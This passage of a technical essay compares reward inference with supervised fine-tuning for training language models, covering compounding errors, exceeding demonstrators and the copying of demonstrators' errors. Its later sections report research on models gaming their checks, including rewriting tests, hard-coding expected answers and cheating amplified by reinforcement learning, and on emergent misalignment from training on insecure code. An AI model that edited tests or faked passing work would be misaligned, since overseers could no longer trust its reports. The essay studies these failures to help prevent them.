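A separate argument for reward inference applies to long responses, even when the prompts are familiar. SFT gives the model no practice in continuing after its own mistakes. If the model picks a wrong token 1% of the time, its chance of making at least one mistake in 100 tokens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. After the first mistake, further mistakes become more likely.

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the imitator's chance of choosing wrongly in the situations the demonstrator reaches. Then

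imitator's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε

The square appears because the imitator has T chances to leave the demonstrator's path, and leaving it can spoil up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the extra cost is at most 1. Doubling the response length to T = 200 raises that limit to 4. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula guarantees nothing, because its limit of 100 is the most any response of that length can cost.

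In some tasks, a model's errors compound severely. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example from Kääriäinen in which a model that errs 1% of the time when continuing correct text makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when continuing its own output.

Their remedy, called DAgger, is interactive correction. The learner acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers as well. After enough rounds,

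learner's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate any available policy could achieve on the situations reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover within a few steps, as when a coding agent has misspelled a variable name, u is small and the cost grows with T instead of T². If some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a database, u can be as large as T, in which case the cost again grows with T².

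DAgger asks the demonstrator for new answers and never infers a reward, whereas the reward-inference loop never goes back to the engineers. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites the DAgger paper to support the claim that inverse reinforcement learning reduces the mismatch between training and use, but the linear bound does not cover its method. Better theoretical support comes from results cited in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), in which inverse reinforcement learning copes better with long tasks if the learner knows what its actions lead to, as it does in text generation.

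### Whether imitation really has the quadratic problem

Foster and colleagues' own result is a challenge to the whole argument. The older analysis counts wrong actions one step at a time. SFT minimizes the log loss, which amounts to fitting the probability of entire responses, and Foster and colleagues show that this makes a large difference. For a demonstrator who always responds in the same way to a given prompt, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

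shortfall from the demonstrator's reward ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and R is the largest total reward a response can earn. The length of the response does not appear. If a reviewer gives each patch a single mark between 0 and 1, R is 1, and the guarantee for a long patch is as good as for a short one. If every token can earn up to one point, R grows with the length, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to it but not to its square.

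The 63% calculation conflicts with this because it assumes a slip rate of 1% per token at any response length. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, the chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in the response stays below a fixed limit, so the slip rate per token must fall as responses get longer.

The result assumes that the same parameters produce every token, as they do in the networks behind language models. It also assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't vary, but behaviour does vary within a group of engineers. When it varies, imitation improves more slowly as demonstrations are added. If every token can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the response's length. But Foster and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects every imitation method, including those that consult the demonstrator during training. If the whole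 response receives a single reward, the number needed still doesn't depend on length.

They also found in experiments that imitators did no worse as episodes got longer in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The same was largely true in a simplified text-generation experiment, though its results were less clear.

The most doubtful condition for language models is that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the case where none does. In the worst case, next-token prediction multiplies the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with the length of the response, and an efficient algorithm that does much better is unlikely to exist. The paper leaves open whether some kinds of interaction with the demonstrator could avoid this.

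Language models do drift in practice. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Braverman and others that measured a model's uncertainty about each successive token of its own text. The uncertainty rose, whereas a perfect model's would stay level. Jelassi and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model with SFT on coding data and found that its outputs resembled the reference solutions less as they got longer. Part of that decline would occur even with a perfect model, because longer texts have more ways to differ, and the paper does not separate this effect of length from drift.

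Compounding errors are a real problem for SFT, but they need not be as bad as the T² bound implies. Training on the model's own outputs addresses them more directly and does not require an inferred reward.

### Results for language models

In 2024, three papers argued for reward inference in language models. All compared it with SFT on the same demonstrations, but none tested whether safe behaviour carried over to new kinds of situation. Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as school mathematics and news summaries. Reward inference slightly improved the quality of responses and made them more varied, but the test questions came from the same datasets. Sun and van der Schaar trained on helpfulness and harmlessness requests from a public collection of conversations, and tested on the same two kinds of request.

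Li and colleagues came closer to testing new situations. Their models' average score on a public leaderboard of general-ability tests rose from 59.47% to 61.03%. These tests differ from the training conversations, but they measure ability, not safety. In another experiment, they used a dataset of response pairs and trained only on the responses people had marked as better. On held-out pairs, the SFT model gave more probability to the worse response, while their models favoured the better one. This suggests that the reward had captured something about quality, although the held-out pairs came from the same dataset.

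They also give a worked example of how the method can preserve what a model already knows. A prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely at first, and the data contain only one of them. SFT raises that response's probability to 1. If rewards can range only from 0 to R, their method raises it to e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is 58% when R equals β and leaves 21% for each of the other two. The KL penalty and the limit on the reward preserve the other responses, so the example would work just as well with a reward from another source.

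Jelassi and colleagues tested transfer more directly. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, prompts the model with part of a demonstration and has it write several continuations, only 8 tokens long in the coding experiments. A frozen copy of the original model turns each continuation, and the demonstrator's own, into a list of numbers called features. A continuation earns more reward if its features resemble the demonstrator's. It earns less if they resemble those of the other continuations, which stops the model from writing the same thing every time.

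They compared this with SFT on the same data, and some of the tests were clearly different from the training material. After training only on Python problems, the models had to solve problems in eight other programming languages:

| Training | Problems solved in other languages |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50.6% |
| SFT | 46.5% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 52.4% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning after a round of SFT | 47.6% |
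| Reinforcement learning on unit tests | 53.1% |

SFT made the model worse at languages it had not trained on, and energy-based fine-tuning made it slightly better. But when energy-based fine-tuning followed a round of SFT, which is the usual order in practice, the model still did worse than before any fine-tuning. The SFT runs used learning rates 5 to 10 times higher, which may account for some of the decline.

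The translation models were trained on clean, formal sentences. On Reddit comments full of slang and typing errors, energy-based fine-tuning scored 0.737 on a standard quality measure, and SFT scored 0.703. On film and television subtitles, they scored almost the same, at 0.700 and 0.701 respectively.

These are the clearest signs that a method other than SFT can generalize better from the same demonstrations. However, energy-based fine-tuning does not infer a reward. It computes each score by comparing the model's text with the demonstrator's text for the same prompt, so it cannot score a response to a prompt that nobody has answered. Replacing the frozen network's weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly on a Python test. The improvement in the other languages did not come from a learned account of what the demonstrators wanted. A more likely cause is training on the model's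 own outputs.

### A study aimed at safety

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (ICLR 2026), Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply reward inference to refusing harmful requests. For each of seven categories of harm, including crime, physical harm, discrimination and privacy, they took 1,000 requests from two public collections. A language model wrote the demonstrations, giving its reasons for refusing in steps of at most five words, followed by a separator and a refusal.

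Cheng and colleagues then inferred a separate reward for each category and trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their main addition is to weight each request. The weight is larger when the model's response differs more from the demonstration, and when the reward model's scores for the two are further apart. They describe requests with large weights as easy in one place and as the most challenging in another, so it's not clear why the weighting works.

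The tests used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, both far smaller than today's leading models. StrongReject measures how well a model resists disguised harmful requests, and 1 is the best score. The WildChat figures are refusal rates on highly toxic requests from real users.

| Method | StrongReject, Llama | WildChat, Llama | StrongReject, Qwen | WildChat, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
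| No further training | 0.41 | 48% | 0.38 | 47% |
| SFT | 0.47 | 51% | 0.50 | 58% |
| GRPO with a conventional reward | 0.81 | 56% | 0.52 | 56% |
| STAIR, which rewards reasoning about safety | 0.88 | 70% | 0.85 | 81% |
| GRPO with inferred rewards | 0.89 | 68% | 0.60 | 72% |
| The same, with weighting | 0.94 | 74% | 0.88 | 82% |

The gap between SFT and the full method is very large, but the two trained on different demonstrations. SFT and the other baselines used a mixture of three existing datasets about helpfulness, safety and resistance to attacks, while the inferred rewards came from the 7,000 new refusals. A model that trains mainly to refuse will probably refuse more than one that trains partly to be helpful, whichever algorithm it uses.

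Comparing the two GRPO rows without weighting comes closer to isolating the effect of the inferred reward, although the data behind the reward also changed. In that comparison, the StrongReject score rose by about 0.08 on both models. Adding the weighting raised it by another 0.04 on Llama and 0.28 on Qwen, so the weighting accounted for more than three quarters of Qwen's improvement over conventional GRPO.

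In another experiment with 3-billion-parameter models, Cheng and colleagues say they trained the baselines, including SFT, on identical data. Their method beat GRPO, the next best, by 4 to 5 points on StrongReject. This could be a direct comparison of inferring a reward with imitation, but it isn't clear that all the methods learned from the same refusals, because one baseline learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

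They also measured refusals on XSTest and on questions about stereotypes from the Do-Not-Answer collection. The full method reached 99% on both with Llama, but a model that refused everything would score 100% on both, and on WildChat. The Llama model trained with the full method did keep its general abilities, solving 88% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 72% for SFT and 86% for the untrained model. It therefore does not refuse everything, but it may still refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

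The stereotype test may closely resemble the training data, because Do-Not-Answer was also a source of training requests. StrongReject is a more convincing test of new situations, because it disguises its requests, while the method's safety demonstrations answered plain ones. A separate test on Llama with three automated attacks is also more convincing. The full method refused 59%, 97% and 65% of the time, against 56%, 57% and 26% for the untrained model, although the paper's text and table disagree about which of the first two attacks each result belongs to. The paper reports no SFT result for these attacks.

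It is also unclear what the reward models had learned. They ranked the demonstration above the model's reply 91% of the time, compared with about 81% for a general-purpose reward model from OpenAI. But the demonstrations have a distinctive layout, with clipped phrases and a separator, and a reward model could rank them higher by recognizing that layout, without judging the refusal. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they kept the prompts used in this comparison out of training. In one of their published examples, the response to the claim that rural children are less clever than city children is a refusal that cites a language barrier. A reward fitted to such refusals may favour refusing without capturing why the request was objectionable.

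All the tests concern harms broadly like those in training. A stricter test would leave a whole category, such as privacy, out of training, then compare SFT and reward inference on that category after training both on the same refusals for the other six. With a separate reward for each category, the method would have no reward designed to score requests in the missing one. A single reward could be applied to those requests and might carry over. Cheng and colleagues trained one on all seven categories together, and it scored 0.918 on StrongReject, slightly worse than the 0.936 for the separate rewards.

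## Whether a model can exceed its demonstrators

The company would like its assistant to repair bugs more reliably than its engineers do. A person who understands the purpose of a task can often do it better than whoever demonstrated it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) claim in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a machine should in principle be able to do this too, if it can work out what a poor demonstrator was trying to do.

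### A perfect model of the demonstrator

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano examines this claim by supposing that a developer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The developer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" version of the problem and thinks it is still far from solved.

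Predicting demonstrators more accurately does not let a model exceed them. If engineers sometimes take shortcuts such as editing tests, a perfect model of them reproduces those shortcuts when a developer runs it. To get better work than the engineers', the developer needs an error model that identifies which parts of their behaviour to drop. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" in reward inference.

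Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the demonstrations can't show which error model is right, and Christiano doubts that anyone can write an accurate one by hand. Human decisions come from many interacting processes, so describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be as hard as describing human behaviour in full. He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is about right. He does not expect this to work for designing a city or running a company. Fixing a well-specified bug is probably more like driving, while judging whether a request is harmful is probably more like setting policy, another of his hard cases.

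An alternative is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this in an easy setting, with some of the true rewards available. Learning the biases helped a little, but it required replacing an exact planner with a neural network, which hurt results far more than learning the biases improved them. Neural networks have improved a lot since then, so the replacement may now do less harm.

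*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong et al., 2022) shows that tiny errors in the human model can ruin the inferred reward. But under an extra assumption about the shape of the human's policy, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. In experiments with several biases, better human models consistently gave better rewards. A model of human errors can therefore be useful without being perfect, but someone still has to supply it.

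### What rankings add

Brown and colleagues attribute the same limit to the goal of ordinary reward inference, which is to find a reward that makes the demonstrator appear near-optimal. If the demonstrator plays badly, that reward gives bad play a high score.

T-REX needs several demonstrations of different quality, ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives a reward to each moment of each demonstration, and training pushes the total for a higher-ranked demonstration above that of a lower-ranked one. The pairwise loss is the same as in the reward-inference loop, but here both items in a pair are demonstrations. T-REX then trains a policy to maximize the fitted reward.

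Suppose three simulated robots run 10, 20 and 30 metres, and the ranking puts the longest run first. A reward for distance fits this order and gives a run of 100 metres a higher score than any demonstration. A reward for resembling the 30-metre run also fits the order but gives no reason to run further. Whether the method outperforms the demonstrations depends on which reward the network learns.

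In Brown and colleagues' main experiments, the demonstrators were partly trained game-playing and robot-control programs, ranked by their true scores. On two of three robot tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality. On the third, it did worse than the demonstrator at one of two levels. It also beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, with more than double the score in four. These are five of the eight:

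| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation from video | Ho and Ermon's discriminator method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |

Only T-REX received the rankings, so the table does not show that inferring a reward is better than imitation when both have the same information. The high Q*bert score is also odd, because the learned reward predicted scores poorly in that game. The policy had found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained. That counts as success in a game, but a coding assistant that finds a new way to pass tests may not have fixed the code.

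T-REX did not need perfect rankings. On one robot task, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. When paid online workers compared the Atari demonstrations, their rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Rankings help because they contain information that the demonstrations lack. A constant reward gives all demonstrations of equal length the same total, so any strict ranking of them rules it out. Unranked patches show that the engineers edit tests less often than they repair faults, but a ranking can also show that editing a test is worse. A low rank marks behaviour as a mistake, which is what Christiano uses the error model to do.

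In a follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calculate how quickly comparisons narrow the set of possible rewards. If each comparison removes half of the set, seven are enough to remove 99% of it. Real comparisons are less informative, since people can't choose them at random from all possible ones. They also prove that the learner will beat the demonstrator if

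best possible total − demonstrator's total > optimization error + 2ε/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the inferred reward for any state, γ is the discount factor, and the optimization error measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, the inequality multiplies ε by 200. If ε is 0.01 and optimization is perfect, the demonstrator must fall short of the best possible total reward by more than 2 for the guarantee to hold. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no total can exceed 100, so an error of 0.5 in a single state removes the guarantee. The learner may still outperform the demonstrator, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Better demonstrators make the condition harder to meet, because they leave less room for improvement.

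The follow-up's method, D-REX, produces rankings without asking anyone to rank. It trains an imitator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. It beat the demonstrators on some robot and Atari tasks. For the coding assistant, noise would spoil a working test edit as easily as a working repair, so the ranking would put both above garbled code without showing that the repair is better than the test edit.

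People usually provide the rankings used to train language models. Sun and van der Schaar point out that annotators are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing one, which is why preference data can help a model exceed its demonstrators. RLHF relies on this, so the improvement depends on judgments that the demonstrations do not contain.

### Training history as a ranking

In another T-REX experiment, Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations by how late in its training the demonstrating program had produced them, assuming that later ones were better. On most tasks, the results were comparable to those with the true ranking. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models.

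They gave a 4-billion-parameter model reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. The trained version served as the teacher and the original as the reference. The inferred reward for a response is log(π_teacher/π_ref), which is high if training made the response more likely. A student trained on this reward with weight λ aims for

log π = log π_teacher + (λ − 1) × (log π_teacher − log π_ref) + a constant for each prompt

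At λ = 1 the student copies the teacher, and at higher values it moves further in the direction that training moved the teacher. At λ = 1.25, the student averaged 48.0% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 46.0% for the teacher, 46.5% for a student trained at λ = 1, and 46.9% for the teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning.

At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall. One explanation, from *D^2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026), is that a fixed weight can move a lot of probability to tokens the teacher rarely predicts. Their method instead limits how far the student's target may move from the teacher at each token.

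An inferred reward can let a language model exceed its demonstrator. However, comparing the two models identifies more correct responses only because the teacher's training checked its answers. If the teacher had learned to edit tests more often, the same formula would make the student edit them even more often than the teacher.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of a reward-inference method, so a trained model's log-probabilities can serve as a reward for each token. To reduce a bias towards short answers, they subtract the log-probabilities of a copy saved halfway through training. In one example, they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct calculation of overtime pay, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit.

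After further training on this reward, the model followed instructions better in tests than the SFT model did. The later copy was closer to the demonstrations than the earlier one, but nobody had checked whether it was more correct. Beating an SFT model also doesn't show that a model has beaten its demonstrators. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a discriminator's score alone did not raise bug-fixing accuracy.

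### Imitators that beat their sources

Plain imitation can exceed its demonstrators too. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next character in records of human chess games. Each model saw only games by players up to a certain rating, and none was shown the board or told the rules. Models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

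They managed this only at a low temperature. Temperature (τ) controls how random the model's choices are. In language models, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely token.

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at temperature τ = 1 can't beat the best expert if all experts contribute equally to every kind of input, because the imitator's average result is then the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. A weak player makes reasonable moves and occasional blunders, and if different players blunder differently, the good move gets the most votes. The chess model trained only on games by 1000-rated players chose the best move, according to a strong chess program, 29.6% of the time at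 τ = 0.001 and 22.6% at τ = 1. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions.

The model trained on chess players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. These players' moves were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this left fewer individual errors to remove. They also say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill denoising and describe two other ways an imitator can exceed its sources. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented facts.

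In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had random wrong beliefs about the rest. The trained model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were so scattered that the right one was usually the most common, even without a majority.

Skill selection works when experts write more about what they know. Suppose one engineer fixes 90% of database bugs and 30% of network bugs, and another has the opposite strengths. Each succeeds 60% of the time on an even mix of the two. If each writes 80% of the patches in their stronger area, an imitator succeeds 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, even at τ = 1. If they split the patches in each area equally, it succeeds 60% of the time. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, models reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough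 experts and they mostly kept to their subjects.

Skill generalization means combining facts when no single expert knows all of them. For example, one expert knows who wrote a book, another knows where that author was born, and the model has to say where the book's author was born. Models answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Their accuracy rose above 60% when they first wrote out the intermediate fact, which turns the problem back into skill selection.

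### Random errors and shared misconceptions

Suppose 60% of experts answer a question correctly, and the other 40% are split evenly among four wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 10%, so picking the most likely answer is always right. If instead 50% of experts share a misconception, 30% are right, and two other wrong answers get 10% each, picking the most likely answer is always wrong.

| | Scattered errors | Shared misconception |
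| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts who are right | 60% | 30% |
| Experts who give the most common wrong answer | 10% | 50% |
| Imitator's accuracy at τ = 1 | 60% | 30% |
| Imitator's accuracy at τ = 0.5 | 90% | 25% |
| Imitator's accuracy when it picks the most likely answer | 100% | 0% |
| Inferred reward for the right answer, minus that for the most common wrong one | 1.79 | −0.51 |

The last row uses the maximum-entropy form with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every answer equal probability. For the misconception, the wrong answer's reward is higher by ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51, so a policy that maximizes this reward always gives the wrong answer. For single answers, halving β when optimizing the reward has the same effect as halving the imitator's temperature. Optimizing the reward therefore removes the scattered errors and reinforces the shared one, as lowering the imitator's temperature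 does.

Long responses complicate this, because a good patch can take many forms. Suppose 95% of the engineers' patches are repairs, spread evenly over 50 versions, and the other 5% are all the same one-line test edit. Each version of the repair then has a probability of 1.9%, so the test edit is the most likely single patch. An unrestricted maximum-entropy reward also ranks it first. A reward model that treats all the repairs as equivalent would avoid this, and so might an imitator that chooses between a repair and a test edit in its first few tokens.

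Adding demonstrators does not correct an error they share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 10% of bug reports mislead most engineers in the same way, even a vote among thousands of engineers will be wrong about 10% of the time.

Language models often serve as demonstrators, and they share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, share more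 of their errors. Demonstrations from several leading models may therefore be less varied than they seem.

Skill selection can help if the people who hold a misconception rarely write about the subject. Abreu and colleagues propose it for this reason. However, they seem to have generated each simulated expert's false beliefs separately, so they did not directly test a misconception that most experts share.

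Correcting an error that most demonstrators share takes knowledge from outside the demonstrations. If most of the engineers who wrote the demonstration patches wrongly believe that a certain function is safe to call, neither sampling at a lower temperature nor inferring a reward from their patches will reveal the mistake. A test that exposes the fault or a reviewer who knows about it could, but a ranking by other engineers with the same belief would not.

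## Whether reward inference avoids copying errors

A model that leaves out its demonstrators' occasional lapses can be safer than an imitator, even if it doesn't outperform the demonstrators. For example, a coding assistant might copy engineers who edit the tests in 1 patch out of 20. Reviewers would catch some of these edits, but developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which can turn a rare fault into the model's usual behaviour.

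### How a few bad demonstrations spread

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures cheating with a small task. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It works with two files, one containing the problem and the other containing the test that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can also pass by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Training rewards the model for passing whatever test it returns. The researchers separately check the expression against the original problem, and count an answer as cheating if it passes the test without solving that problem.

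The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that sometimes cheated unprompted when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the demonstrations that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. Cheating answers also passed, so they stayed in and made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples.

After SFT on this data, the models almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning on the test then made cheating common, in some models within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B eventually cheated more than 96% of the time, though neither learned to cheat when the researchers skipped SFT. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the SFT data and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

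Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the SFT data at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% cheating whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, but took longer at 5%. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% cheating when the share was 5%, and at roughly 50% when it was 10% or 20%.

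The cheating also changed form on new tasks. The demonstrations had shown Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct how to tamper with a test, but on HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, it wrote the expected answers to the visible tests directly into its code. A monitoring model flagged 38% of the passing solutions as cheating, up from 3% before any of this training.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally, so a few cheating demonstrations can give it something to work on. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze when cheating then grows. They assume a fixed verifier, an automatic check such as a set of tests, that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of cheats among the answers that pass. They show that q rises when

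(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Changing the model's parameters in the directions s_H, s_G and s_N makes cheating, correct and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour cheating answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so an increase in cheating can lead to further increases.

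In the simplest case, there is one problem and the model has one adjustable score for each of the three kinds of answer. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so training increases cheating relative to correct answers only if cheating is already more common. If the model solves a hard problem 1 time in 1,000 and cheats on it 1 time in 100, training pushes it towards cheating. On an easy problem, the same training favours correct answers. o4-mini cheated when it was stuck, so its cheating examples may have taught the model to cheat on hard problems, where training can make cheating dominant. A real network shares its parameters across problems, so a habit learned on hard ones can spread to easy ones.

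Moya and colleagues also prove that no method using only the verifier's feedback can guarantee a reduction in cheating without reducing correct answers. If two kinds of answer both pass the verifier, the training record is the same whichever kind is correct. A KL penalty has the same limit, because it adds no information about correctness.

### What imitators conclude about the demonstrator

Even without reinforcement learning, SFT can teach a model behaviour that isn't in the training data. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

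*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from that experiment. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers paired with user requests for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The assistant's answers were identical in the two insecure-code datasets, so the code alone could not have caused the misalignment. Betley's group suggested that a legitimate request explains the flaws without any bad intent by the assistant.

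If that is right, plain imitation already involves a rough inference about why the demonstrator acted as it did. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes one such account, the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters from its pretraining text and later training brings out one of them. Examples of sabotage suggest a malicious or sarcastic character, who behaves badly in other situations too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features that fit this account. Strengthening single features made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the features in misaligned models returned those models to nearly normal behaviour.

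A less dramatic explanation is that fine-tuning has the most effect on a model's responses to prompts that resemble the training data. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the distance between a prompt and the training data, measured inside the original model, strongly predicts how misaligned the fine-tuned model's response will be. Both explanations could be partly right, because the distance can predict which responses are affected without explaining why they are malicious.

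The company's many good patches may not prevent the 5% that are bad from having a wider effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the system prompt included an instruction to put the answer in a Python string, which resembled the insecure examples. Some misalignment also appeared with only 5% insecure code. An assistant trained on the company's patches could likewise pass ordinary safety tests and misbehave in contexts that resemble the bad patches. However, a hurried test edit is a milder fault than a hidden security flaw, so the effect could be much weaker or absent.

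Inoculation prompting tries to change what a model learns from bad demonstrations. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. They added an instruction to hard-code the answer to each training prompt, then left it out after training. The model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, greatly reduced emergent misalignment by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. They suspect that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

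The company could use this method without knowing which patches are bad. It could tell the model in every training prompt to make the tests pass by any means, including editing the tests, and drop that instruction when the assistant ships. The instruction amounts to an error model written in plain English, and the method requires no inferred reward. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiments, the method also helped when half the examples were correct solutions, and did no significant harm when all of them were.

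Inoculation can be fragile, though. In another of their experiments, it was much less effective when the prompt told the model to "respond" instead of "behave" as if the user's solution was correct. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still become misaligned under innocent system prompts, such as one asking for a truthful assistant. Khalifa and colleagues used inoculation during reinforcement learning, and cheating almost disappeared once they removed the instruction. However, the model solved fewer problems early in training and only partly recovered.

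Removing bad demonstrations may not be enough when the demonstrator is a model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a model to cheat at computer chess and had it write 100,000 sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the sequences. The copy tried to hack the chess game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original. No one reading the numbers would have found a cheating example to remove. But the copy started from the same model as the teacher and learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. The result is therefore a concern for developers who train models on their own models' outputs, but much less so for a company that trains on its engineers' patches.

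### Combining a verifier with demonstrations

Since a verifier can't reveal which of its passing answers are wrong, that information has to come from elsewhere. Damani and colleagues get it from demonstrations. Their method, verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), uses the reward

reward(x, y) = V(x, y) × D(x, y)

VARL's reward for an answer is V × D, where V is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it doesn't, and D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration. A failing answer gets no reward, however human it looks, and a passing answer gets little if it looks machine-made. If VARL used log D instead of D, a passing answer would get a lower reward than a failing one, because log D is never positive.

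Because V already rules out failing answers, Damani and colleagues train the discriminator only on model outputs that pass. They can also choose what input the discriminator gets. In the bug-fixing experiment, which also used VARL, they removed the model's reasoning and gave the discriminator the finished program.

In the second task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to write stories, using 25,000 Reddit writing prompts with highly rated human stories. The verifier was a language model that judged whether the model's story was better than the human one, and the discriminator received short descriptions of each story's plot, characters and style. VARL raised the share of stories that beat the human version from 2% to 22%, according to a different, stronger judge.

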